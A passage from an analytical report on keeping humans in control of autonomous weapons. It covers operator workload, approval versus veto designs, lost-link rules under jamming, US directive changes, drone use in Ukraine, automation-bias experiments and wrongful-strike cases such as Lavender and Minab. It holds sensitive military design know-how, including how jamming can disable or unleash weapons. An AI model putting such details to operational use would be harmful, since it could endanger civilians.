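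A second operator shortens the queue but creates coordination problems. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three simulated drones with one operator who had three drones and extra software tools. Both had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building. The team missed 1 per cent of the vehicles and the single operator missed 3 per cent. However, the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, against three and a half for the single operator. If two weapon operators duplicate each other's work, they may judge one target twice while the time for another runs out.

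### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. The basic formula is

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

where neglect time is how long a robot can do without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it back on track. A drone that can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a drone spends waiting for the operator to the interaction time. If each drone waits two minutes, the fan-out drops from ten to four. In their own simulation, waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, and the smaller reduction was for a veto design with a 30-second window.

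In the formula, a neglected robot performs worse until the operator returns. But a proposed strike has a deadline, so fan-out is at best an upper limit on how many weapons one operator can control.

How many drones one operator can handle depends heavily on the task. In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, people controlled between one and twelve aircraft. Operators in Porat and colleagues' study could monitor the health of about 15 drones. In another test, ten experienced operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three completed the task with any success, and the other seven gave up. Even with extra software tools, a single operator couldn't control more than three drones.

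A much larger number comes from a US military research programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In field exercises at Fort Campbell in 2021, a commander wearing a virtual reality headset directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones through an urban training site. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from body sensors and a model of visual load, and only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates indicated overload. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of drones, emphasises that the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The overload came often but "just for a few minutes at a time", as Adams told Oregon State University. Such brief overload may be tolerable in a search of several city blocks, but a whole missile attack can begin and end within a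 few minutes.

The commander in these exercises assigned tasks to groups of robots, such as surveying a building, and did not approve strikes. The robots responded automatically to printed markers that stood in for enemies and bombs. The study therefore supports the claim that one person can direct a hundred robots, but it provides no evidence that one person can judge strikes proposed by a hundred weapons.

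Operators may find a sudden increase in drones harder to handle than a large number of them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked them which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The participants were online volunteers doing a very simple task, so the finding is only suggestive for trained crews. In a saturation attack, a crew's screen might go from empty to full within seconds.

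A supplier's claim that one operator can control sixteen munitions is hard to judge without knowing how many decisions the operator will have to make. If each munition proposes a target every five minutes, the operator will receive 192 proposals an hour. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take 64 minutes.

### Whether a veto solves the speed problem

A common argument for veto designs is that approval is too slow. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a human handles the "decide" step. A veto design does remove the wait for approval.

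To veto a strike for good reason, the operator still has to notice the proposal, understand it, decide and transmit the answer. If 13.6 seconds is too short to recognise a friendly helicopter before approving a strike on it, it is also too short to do so before vetoing the strike. The veto mainly changes what happens to the targets that nobody had time to judge. In the example with four slower missiles, a veto design shoots at the fourth object. That may save the ship, but if the object is a returning helicopter, it may kill the helicopter's crew.

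The veto has some small advantages. The operator still has to look at each strike, but doesn't have to press anything for those he or she agrees with, which saves perhaps a second each. A veto can also come later than an approval if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, which would add up to 5.6 seconds in the ship example. But an approval design could have the same abort function, which would let its operator withdraw an approval.

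One possible remedy is to set a minimum time for the human decision. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* considers a minimum of five seconds and warns that it would be a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons had no such delay. Operators in Porat and colleagues' study took about five seconds just to detect a fault, so a minimum that short might slow the weapon without giving anyone enough time to judge the strike.

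The Cipher Brief calls this combination "the worst of both options". It advises slowing the system or narrowing its scope until a real review is possible, or else acknowledging that the decision is effectively autonomous and designing the controls to match. That seems right, and it applies to approval designs too, because an operator who approves everything for lack of time exercises no more judgement than one who vetoes nothing. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure can leave people with only a marginal role in a decision even when they keep formal authority over the use of force.

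### The reply from saturation attacks

Defenders of veto designs can accept all of this and reply that the weapon is meant to act without human judgement in a saturation attack, when more missiles arrive at once than a crew can judge. Cummings writes in Technology and Society that some defensive systems have the authority to launch by themselves because people often can't respond in time to threats such as incoming rockets. If fifteen missiles are approaching and the crew can judge three, an approval design leaves twelve unopposed. Few harmless objects fly at 900 metres per second just above the waves, so most strikes a veto design makes without human judgement will be right. US policy makes an exception for defences of this kind.

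The reply is convincing for fast missiles at sea, but it means the important human decision comes earlier. Someone has to decide that an attack is likely, that friendly aircraft are out of the way, and that the weapon may now fire automatically at objects of a certain speed and height in a certain direction. Cummings similarly argues that the most meaningful control over offensive weapons lies in choosing the targets and conditions beforehand. A commander may have hours for that decision. Once the attack begins, the veto can stop an obvious mistake, but nobody should count it as a human judgement on each strike.

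The reply applies to fewer cases than "missile defence" might suggest. In the ship example, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would leave the crew more than seven minutes, enough time to judge several drones one by one. Drones are also easier to confuse with other aircraft than a missile skimming the sea at 900 metres per second is.

Firing by default also uses up interceptors. Robertson said that a ship's magazine is limited and that the Carney's crew learned to use the ship's five-inch gun on the more predictable targets, Nieberg reports. An attacker who knows that a ship will fire at everything can send cheap drones first and hold back the missiles until the ship runs out of interceptors.

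## Decide what the weapon does when the link fails

The ship's time budget included one second for the operator's command to reach the weapon, on the assumption that it would arrive. Many armed drones depend on a radio link, which a hill can block and an enemy can jam with radio noise. Without the link, the operator can't authorize a strike under an approval design or stop one under a veto design.

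Suppose the drone in the truck example flies behind a ridge just after sending its proposal, and the operator sees that the supposed launcher is a removal van. With an approval design, the operator doesn't approve the strike, and the van drives on. With a veto design, the operator presses the veto button, but the ridge blocks the command and the drone strikes when the twenty seconds run out. If the truck had really been a launcher, losing the link would have let it escape under the approval design but not under the veto design.

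The link also carries the weapon's proposals and pictures to the operator, and this direction can fail while commands still get through. In an approval design, the operator might then approve a target without a current view of it, so a designer may want to block commands when the picture is old. In a veto design, the operator may never learn that a veto window has opened. A screen with no alerts could mean that the drone has found nothing or that it is about to strike, so the screen has to show the state of the link as well as the targets. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls for "transparent feedback on system status", which ought to include the state of the link.

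### Lost, late, jammed and false messages

If the weapon simply keeps its default when messages go wrong, the two designs fail as follows:

| Fault | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | A lost yes causes a missed strike | A lost no causes a wrongful strike |
| Late message | A yes may arrive after the scene has changed | A no may arrive after the strike |
| Jamming | No strikes while it lasts | No vetoes while it lasts |
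| False message | A false yes causes a strike nobody ordered | A false no blocks a legitimate strike |

Message delay shortens a veto window at both ends. If each message takes three seconds, the operator learns of a 20-second window when 17 seconds are left and must send a veto at least three seconds before it closes, which leaves 14 seconds to decide. If each message took ten seconds, the operator would have no time to decide.

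In an approval design, delay makes the approval out of date. With the same three-second delay each way and ten seconds for the operator to decide, the approval reaches the weapon 16 seconds after the camera took the picture. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 220 metres in that time. One remedy is to timestamp each approval and have the weapon ignore any that are too old.

Jamming is worse than random loss of the link because the enemy can choose the time and place, and may cut off every weapon in an area at once. An enemy has more reason to jam an approval design, because blocking approval protects its launchers. Jamming a veto design lets the strikes go ahead, which helps the enemy only if the weapon is likely to hit decoys or the weapon's own side. But armies also jam for other purposes, such as disrupting reconnaissance drones, and that jamming can block a veto by accident.

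Forging a command is usually much harder than blocking one, because the weapon can check a coded signature on each message. An approval design is more vulnerable to a successful forgery, since a false yes can start a strike. Decoys can mislead the operator in either design, even if nobody interferes with the link. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and false signals ("spoofing") among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, so a US programme has to account for them in the design even though the enemy causes them.

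### The choice of lost-link rule

A weapon doesn't have to keep its default when it loses contact. Designers can choose among six basic rules:

| Rule | What the weapon does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Continues its flight but makes no strike until the link returns | An enemy can protect targets by jamming |
| Return | Flies back to its base or to where the link last worked | Uses fuel and loses sight of the target |
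| Loiter | Circles and waits for the link | Uses fuel, and gives the enemy time to shoot it down |
| Self-destruct | Destroys itself | A brief dropout costs the whole weapon, and debris falls on whatever is below |
| Continue on the selected target | Finishes an attack that the operator authorised | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Continue searching | Finds and attacks new targets | Nobody has selected the targets or can stop the strikes |

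Under the first four rules, the weapon does not strike, at least for the time being. The rules differ in what happens to the weapon, so its price matters. One-way attack drones can cost as little as $400, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief about the war in Ukraine. Losing one to a cautious rule costs little, though the launcher it would have hit may still fire. An expensive reusable drone is worth bringing home if it can navigate without help.

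Some rules only postpone the decision. A loitering weapon eventually runs low on fuel, and a one-way munition that returns may have no way to land. Designers can deal with this by putting the rules in sequence. A drone might hold for ten seconds, loiter for five minutes, fly back towards its last point of contact, and finally crash in an empty field chosen before launch. A reviewer should ask for the whole sequence, because in prolonged jamming the weapon will reach the last step.

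If the weapon continues to the selected target after the link fails, it follows the operator's decision, but the operator can no longer change it. This matters more the earlier contact ends. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a pedestrian could walk about 25 metres towards the target. A cruise missile might be out of contact for hours.

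The rule also relies on the tracking software staying on the same object. If a car passes in front of the launcher, the software may start following the car. If smoke hides the launcher, the software may search for something similar nearby. A strict version of the rule makes the weapon abandon the attack when it loses track of the target, while a loose version lets it keep searching for a replacement. The manual may describe both versions in the same words.

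Continuing to search for targets after the link fails reduces human control the most. An approval design that follows this rule operates without human control whenever an enemy jams the link. The manufacturer can truthfully say that a human approves every strike made while the link is working, but those may be only a small share of the strikes in a heavily jammed area.

A weapon with a human veto that holds fire when the link fails must be able to tell whether it has received no veto because the operator has no objection or because the radio has stopped working.

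### Permission that expires

One way to make that distinction is to give the weapon permission to strike that soon expires unless renewed. The operator's station might send a signal every second, with each signal restarting a timer on the weapon. If no signal arrives before the timer runs out, the weapon loses its permission to strike, even in a veto design.

The timer has to allow for a few lost signals. Suppose signals are sent once a second and lost at random, and the permission lapses after five missed in a row. If the link loses 10 per cent of signals, the permission will lapse by mistake about once every 31 hours. If it loses half, the permission will lapse about once a minute, and the weapon will be nearly useless. Raising the limit to 15 missed signals would reduce those lapses to about one every 18 hours, but it would also let the weapon strike for up to 15 seconds after the link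 has failed, when no veto can reach it.

A veto design is safest when its timer is much shorter than its veto window. With a five-second timer and a twenty-second window, the weapon can never strike a target it found after losing contact, because its permission lapses before the window closes. It can still complete a strike it announced before losing contact, but only if the operator had at least fifteen seconds of working link to stop it.

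An automatic signal shows that the station is transmitting, but the operator might be asleep or busy with a second drone. For the weapon to stop when the operator stops responding, renewal has to depend on something the operator does, such as holding down a switch. Even that shows only that someone is present. An operator who presses a button every thirty seconds hasn't necessarily looked at any of the targets, and may soon press it out of habit. Renewal therefore extends a general permission and doesn't amount to approval of each strike.

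If permission expires on a timer, an enemy who blocks the signal for longer than the timer allows can switch the weapon off. A veto design with such a timer has the same weakness to jamming as an approval design. That may be acceptable for a drone hunting trucks, but it could be disastrous for a remote interceptor battery, because an attacker could jam the battery just before the missiles arrive. Jamming is less of a concern on a ship, where a cable can connect the crew's console to the gun.

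Permission can also expire at a set time or outside a set area, without any signal. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes this in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and set a maximum level of autonomy for each, valid for a limited period. The weapon would carry this map from launch and drop to its "most restrictive mode" when the period ended or it crossed a boundary. It could follow these limits under jamming by using its own clock and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the weapon's measured movements.

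Inertial navigation drifts, so Carey would bar a weapon from operating autonomously in any cell where its position might be too uncertain. A weapon whose navigation drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, for example, could be 200 metres off after 20 kilometres. That error might be acceptable in an empty forest but not beside a village.

Jamming can't disable a weapon that uses this kind of permission, but it can prevent the commander from withdrawing the permission early. If refugees enter a cell ten minutes into a thirty-minute period, no one can alert a jammed weapon to them during the remaining twenty minutes, so it has to recognise them itself. A renewal signal limits that gap to a few seconds but lets an enemy end the permission by jamming, so a designer has to choose which weakness to accept.

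### The US lost-communications rule

The United States used to have an explicit rule for this situation. The first edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones. If communications were "degraded or lost", such a weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. It could finish that attack or follow any of the four more cautious rules, but it could not continue searching.

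The Department of Defense reissued this edition with administrative changes in 2017 and cancelled it in January 2023, but reviewers may still come across it. Its replacement omits the lost-communications sentence. The paragraph that contained it now lets semi-autonomous weapons skip senior review if they have no modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any weapon with an autonomous mode must therefore go through review.

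Choosing new targets after losing contact appears to be an autonomous mode. If so, a US weapon built to do it needs senior approval before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the old rule, so it was not an absolute ban. The main thing lost with the old rule is a plain requirement that a test team could check by switching off the radio.

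Another, partly overlapping requirement in the 2023 text is that weapons complete engagements within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. Such limits would still allow a drone that lost contact to hunt for new targets within the intended area and period.

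The exemptions for defensive weapons require operator supervision. Under the Department of Defense's definition, that supervision has to work even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and failure includes jamming and poor communications. On a straightforward reading, a veto design that keeps striking while nobody can reach it is not operator-supervised.

What the weapon does when the link fails matters more than it did under the old edition, when people were expected to be near such weapons and able to shut them down by hand. The 2023 edition lets a networked weapon defend a base from somewhere else. Scharre points out that it also lets supervised weapons defend uncrewed vessels without senior approval. In both cases, a link may be the only way to stop the weapon.

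These rules may have changed again, because the president ordered an update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order also requires a yearly review and says that AI for national security must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, which nobody can do for a drone that has lost contact. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A reviewer should check whether the latest edition of the directive says anything about lost communications.

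### What drones do in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these rules on a large scale. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other assessments put the depth at 15 to 20 kilometres. According to the Lieber Institute article, jamming routinely cuts the link between drone and operator inside this zone. The operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to the target, hundreds of metres before impact, and the drone finishes the attack by itself.

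These drones follow the rule of continuing to the selected target. Just Security notes that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 munition could do the same, although their operators usually flew them until the final dive. The drones in Operation Spiderweb may have gone a little further, because they could identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras. A drone that lost contact might therefore have picked one aircraft from a group that a human had already chosen.

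There is less evidence on weapons that select their own targets. The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy "remains rare" in Ukraine, and that most systems there use autonomy to steer in the final seconds, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. It describes one Ukrainian exception, an interceptor drone called Octopus, which is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without human approval for each one. Because Octopus targets drones, its mistakes are less likely to kill people than those of a weapon that targets vehicles.

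Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security reports that it can apparently find, select and attack targets without a control link. If this is right, Russia has fielded a weapon that can keep searching for targets after its link fails. But the claim comes from Russia's opponent and covers only what the V2U can do, not how often it has chosen its own targets in combat or how often it chose correctly.

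Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country needs to remove drone operators from the battlefield, partly because Russia hunts them. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. The Cipher Brief says Ukraine wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country in the near term, and ultimately wants full autonomy. Remote operation would make Ukraine depend even more on its links to the drones, until full autonomy removed the need for them.

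The available figures show how much Ukraine relies on drones, but little about how well drones perform without a link. In 2025 Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion to buy millions of one-way attack drones. Ukrainian officials said that by the end of the year, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed. That figure doesn't show how many drones missed, lost contact, or had software that could finish the attack. The two opinion articles, in The Cipher Brief and from the Lieber Institute, give no hit rates for drones with or without a link. A procurement officer should ask the supplier for both rates, measured against similar targets under similar jamming. A combined rate could look good just because most of the attacks took place where the link worked.

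#### Fibre-optic control

Some drones are immune to radio jamming because their video and commands travel through a thin glass fibre that unwinds as they fly. The operator can watch the target and call off the attack until moments before impact, so a fibre-optic drone may give its operator more control than a radio drone that guides itself on the final approach.

The cable's spool adds weight and limits the drone's range. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap, so a fibre-optic drone still needs a lost-link rule, but an enemy can't trigger that rule with a jammer.

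Remote-control links have also worked well enough at the front to be used for long periods. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in a row while people controlled them from safe locations. It doesn't say whether the robots used radio or cable.

### Whether jamming rules out approval

Carey argues in the Lieber Institute article that the war in Ukraine has left the requirement for human approval of every strike "effectively dead". Approval needs a working link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and all three are often missing in Ukraine. Carey accepts that fibre-optic drones avoid jamming and that approval still works in calmer places. A more careful claim is that approval of each strike can't be the main safeguard, because modern electronic warfare removes the conditions it needs.

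Some of Carey's own evidence suggests the opposite. An approval design needs the link when the operator approves the strike, but not necessarily afterwards. If an operator picks out a launcher from 500 metres away and the drone then loses contact and hits it, a human has approved that strike. The drones that finish their attacks after lock-on therefore show that approval can survive jamming. The operator loses the chance to abort in the last few seconds, but that is a much smaller loss than losing the choice of target.

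Whether approval can work against a particular jammer depends mainly on two distances from the target: where the operator can recognise it and the drone can lock on, and where jamming cuts the link. If the operator can recognise a truck at 800 metres and the link fails at 500, the operator has time to decide, but only 11 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. If the link fails at three kilometres, the truck may be a few pixels on the screen, and approval would mean very little. Better cameras increase the first distance and stronger jammers increase the second, so a result from one year may not hold in the next.

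The operator can decide whether to strike some targets long before the drone enters the jammed area. A bridge doesn't move, so an approval given an hour earlier still applies to the right object, although the people crossing it may have changed. Approval to strike a moving truck goes out of date within seconds.

Carey also contends that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because an operator who approves targets in seconds merely adds a human signature to the machine's judgement. That is a fair criticism of rushed approval, but jamming has a different effect. If a jammer blocks the operator's approval, a weapon designed to hold fire without it misses the strike, but no one has approved a target without scrutiny.

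That cost may be tolerable when drones are cheap. If jamming stops half of the drones before their operators can approve a strike, it takes two drones on average to make one attack, which adds $400 at the lowest price. If jamming stops 19 out of 20, it takes 20 drones and $8,000. The expense may still be acceptable, but the operators have to fly 20 missions, and each one may expose them to attack. If jamming stops every drone, sending more won't help.

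Jamming is also a poor reason to choose a veto design over an approval design. A veto needs a link just as much, and a veto design that keeps striking while jammed is an unsupervised weapon. Armed forces that expect to lose contact have to choose between missing some targets and allowing strikes that nobody can stop. That choice depends partly on how often the link will fail, which is included in the calculation near the end of the report.

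Carey's map of cells makes the second choice more careful by having a named commander accept the risk for a particular area and period. It makes most sense where approval is impossible and the commander has good reason to believe no civilians or friendly troops are in the area. Carey admits that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work". The map also sets a limit on the weapon before it takes off, which a rule to keep searching when the link fails doesn't do by itself.

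Carey notes that the UK's armed forces minister has called for a human in the loop while insisting that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". These positions are compatible if a commander decides when to remove the human. But if the weapon changes mode whenever it loses contact, an enemy can remove the human by jamming the link.

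## How approval designs fail

When jamming cuts the link between an operator and a weapon that needs approval to strike, the usual result is a missed strike. Such a weapon attacks the wrong target only if a person approved the strike, the command was forged, or the weapon strayed from its target. People approve wrongful strikes for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, an extra minute helps an operator who is rushing, but not one whose map shows a barracks where there is now a school.

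### Approval without judgement

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) directly tested approval as a safeguard in airline cockpits. They gave 30 Boeing 757 pilots eight descents to fly while air traffic control sent them instructions. The automation proposed how to respond, and the pilots could disallow its proposals. Each descent contained a different conflict. Sometimes the instruction contained incompatible goals, and sometimes it was sound but the automation was about to carry it out badly.

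The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were worst at noticing bad execution, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson gives an example in *Identifying and mitigating risks*. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because the limits may no longer apply. If the new runway is just beside the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to obey those limits, and pilots often don't notice that they were deleted. Similarly, an operator could approve an attack on a launcher and not notice that the software also sent a second munition at the truck parked next to it.

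A person can open the right screen and still miss the problem. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the relevant page of the flight computer missed the error on it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. A log showing that an operator opened a target's file is therefore weak evidence that the operator examined it.

Making approval easier can also make it worse. In a 1999 experiment that Olson describes, pilots who used a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer knew less about what their aircraft was doing. They were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above their current one. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call this an impossible goal, which a pilot could catch by comparing two numbers. When the aircraft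 unexpectedly climbed, the pilots reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. A pre-filled approval screen with one button to press might have the same effect on a weapon's operator.

Olson's 1999 dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control, as expected, but also to low trust in the automation, so distrusting the machine was no protection. Telling operators to be suspicious of targeting software may do little unless they also know what to look for.

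The experiments tested only management by consent, so they don't show that a veto would have worked better. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* found that the 206 airline pilots surveyed strongly preferred consent, mostly because it gave them control, though automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point. A reviewer should treat a crew's report of feeling in control as evidence only of how the crew feels.

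One remedy is a screen that states what the weapon will do once approved, including anything the operator didn't ask for. The statement has to be short, because clutter is part of the problem. A test team can check whether it works by blanking the screen just after an approval and asking the operator what they authorised.

#### Lavender

Sometimes the operator approves targets with little scrutiny. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that early in the Gaza war Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets proposed by a system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The magazine's anonymous sources described spending about twenty seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said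 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts differ on how carefully people checked. A reviewer could settle that question for another system with two numbers, the software's error rate and the operators' refusal rate. The share of proposals that become wrongful strikes is at least the error rate minus the refusal rate. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and operators approve 990, they have approved at least 90 wrong ones, because they refused only ten. The refusal rate is in the log. The error rate is harder to get, because someone has to investigate a sample of proposals without relying on the software's own evidence.

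### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, can affect even operators who have looked at the target and formed their own view.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with twelve rounds. In each round, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random or whether their answers were correct.

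| Result | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept the identification after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |

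The second experiment replicated the first with a larger and more varied group. When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a version that only displayed its verdict in a text box. This suggests that a plain label on a weapon's screen could be about as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

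Deferring to the robot wasn't necessarily foolish. In the first experiment, participants who changed their answer had been only 49 per cent confident in it on average, against 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and an unsure person has good reason to follow a more capable partner. But they had no way to discover that the robot was guessing. An operator who never learns whether past strikes hit the right target is in the same position, so commanders should report the results of each attack to the person who approved it.

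Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble military target identification. The task was very hard by design, and the participants were students and online volunteers, not trained crews. Participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, which supports human approval.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with hidden features belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their own.

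Respondents switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident about it, and further knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

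The 23 per cent includes rounds in which the advice matched the respondent's first answer, which helps explain why it is far below the figures in the robot experiments. If the advice differed from the first answer in about half of the rounds, and almost nobody switched when it matched, respondents switched in roughly 46 per cent of the rounds in which it differed.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias. Some of the advice was correct, and respondents averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, so many of them had good reason to listen. The curve doesn't prove that teaching operators about AI would make them more careful, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background and didn't assign it. Few respondents were real experts, as only 25 answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The middle of the curve is the worrying part for a weapons programme, because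 a short familiarisation course may leave an operator there.

Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted a robot's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. But they were describing their own reasoning, and people may not reliably report why they agreed with a machine. The advice was also about ethics, and a person who rejects a machine's moral judgment could still believe it when it identifies a truck as a launcher.

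Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But most participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study changed their answers after hearing from the robot, even though they had already committed to them, so deliberating first may not be enough. Recording the operator's first judgement at least shows how often operators change it after seeing the recommendation. This takes time, so it suits a munition circling a parked vehicle better than a ship under attack.

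Another remedy, though a limited one, is to have operators practise without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away. Operators may therefore need this practice before they first use the software, with examples from a source other than the software.

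### A correct procedure applied to false data

An operator who has plenty of time and thinks independently will still approve a wrongful strike if the evidence is false and nothing on the screen shows that it is.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was labelled as a military facility, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the error to outdated data. If so, anyone who checked the coordinates against the target list would have found a match.

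AI's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the site. It also described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions only AI in its headline. David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

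The Pentagon's investigation began in March. The military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In late October the Pentagon still had not published them.

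Keating notes that US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds. Careful review is still possible at that pace, because many people can review targets in parallel and a fixed building can be studied weeks in advance. At two hours per target, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours to review, which fifty analysts working eight-hour days could finish in five days. When fixed targets get too little review time, the cause is often a shortage of staff, which a commander or a legislature can correct.

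Palantir responded by changing Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This may catch contradictions between reports, but it can't reveal that a building has changed use if every report in the system predates the change. A stronger rule would date each item of evidence and block approval when the newest item is too old. Even then, a school can look much like an office from above, so someone has to look for signs of what the building is used for, such as children arriving in the morning.

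#### The Chinese ship

False evidence also nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared earlier that year to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo and misidentified it. Officials found the error shortly before the operation, when military planes were already in the air.

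It isn't publicly known how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake, so there isn't enough evidence to establish that this was automation bias, though Keating calls it an apparent "textbook example." Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

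A commander who receives such a report may not know that a chatbot contributed to it. Labeling a claim's source can help if the label stays attached as the claim moves up the chain of command, so that "the cargo is nuclear" still carries the note "a chatbot's reading of one document, unconfirmed". But this depends on the analyst writing the label.

For the three recent cases, the evidence about AI's part stands as follows:

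| Case | On firm ground | Reported or alleged | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Israel's military has the system and uses it in intelligence work | Errors in up to 10% of cases, with people acting as a rubber stamp | How carefully people checked each target |
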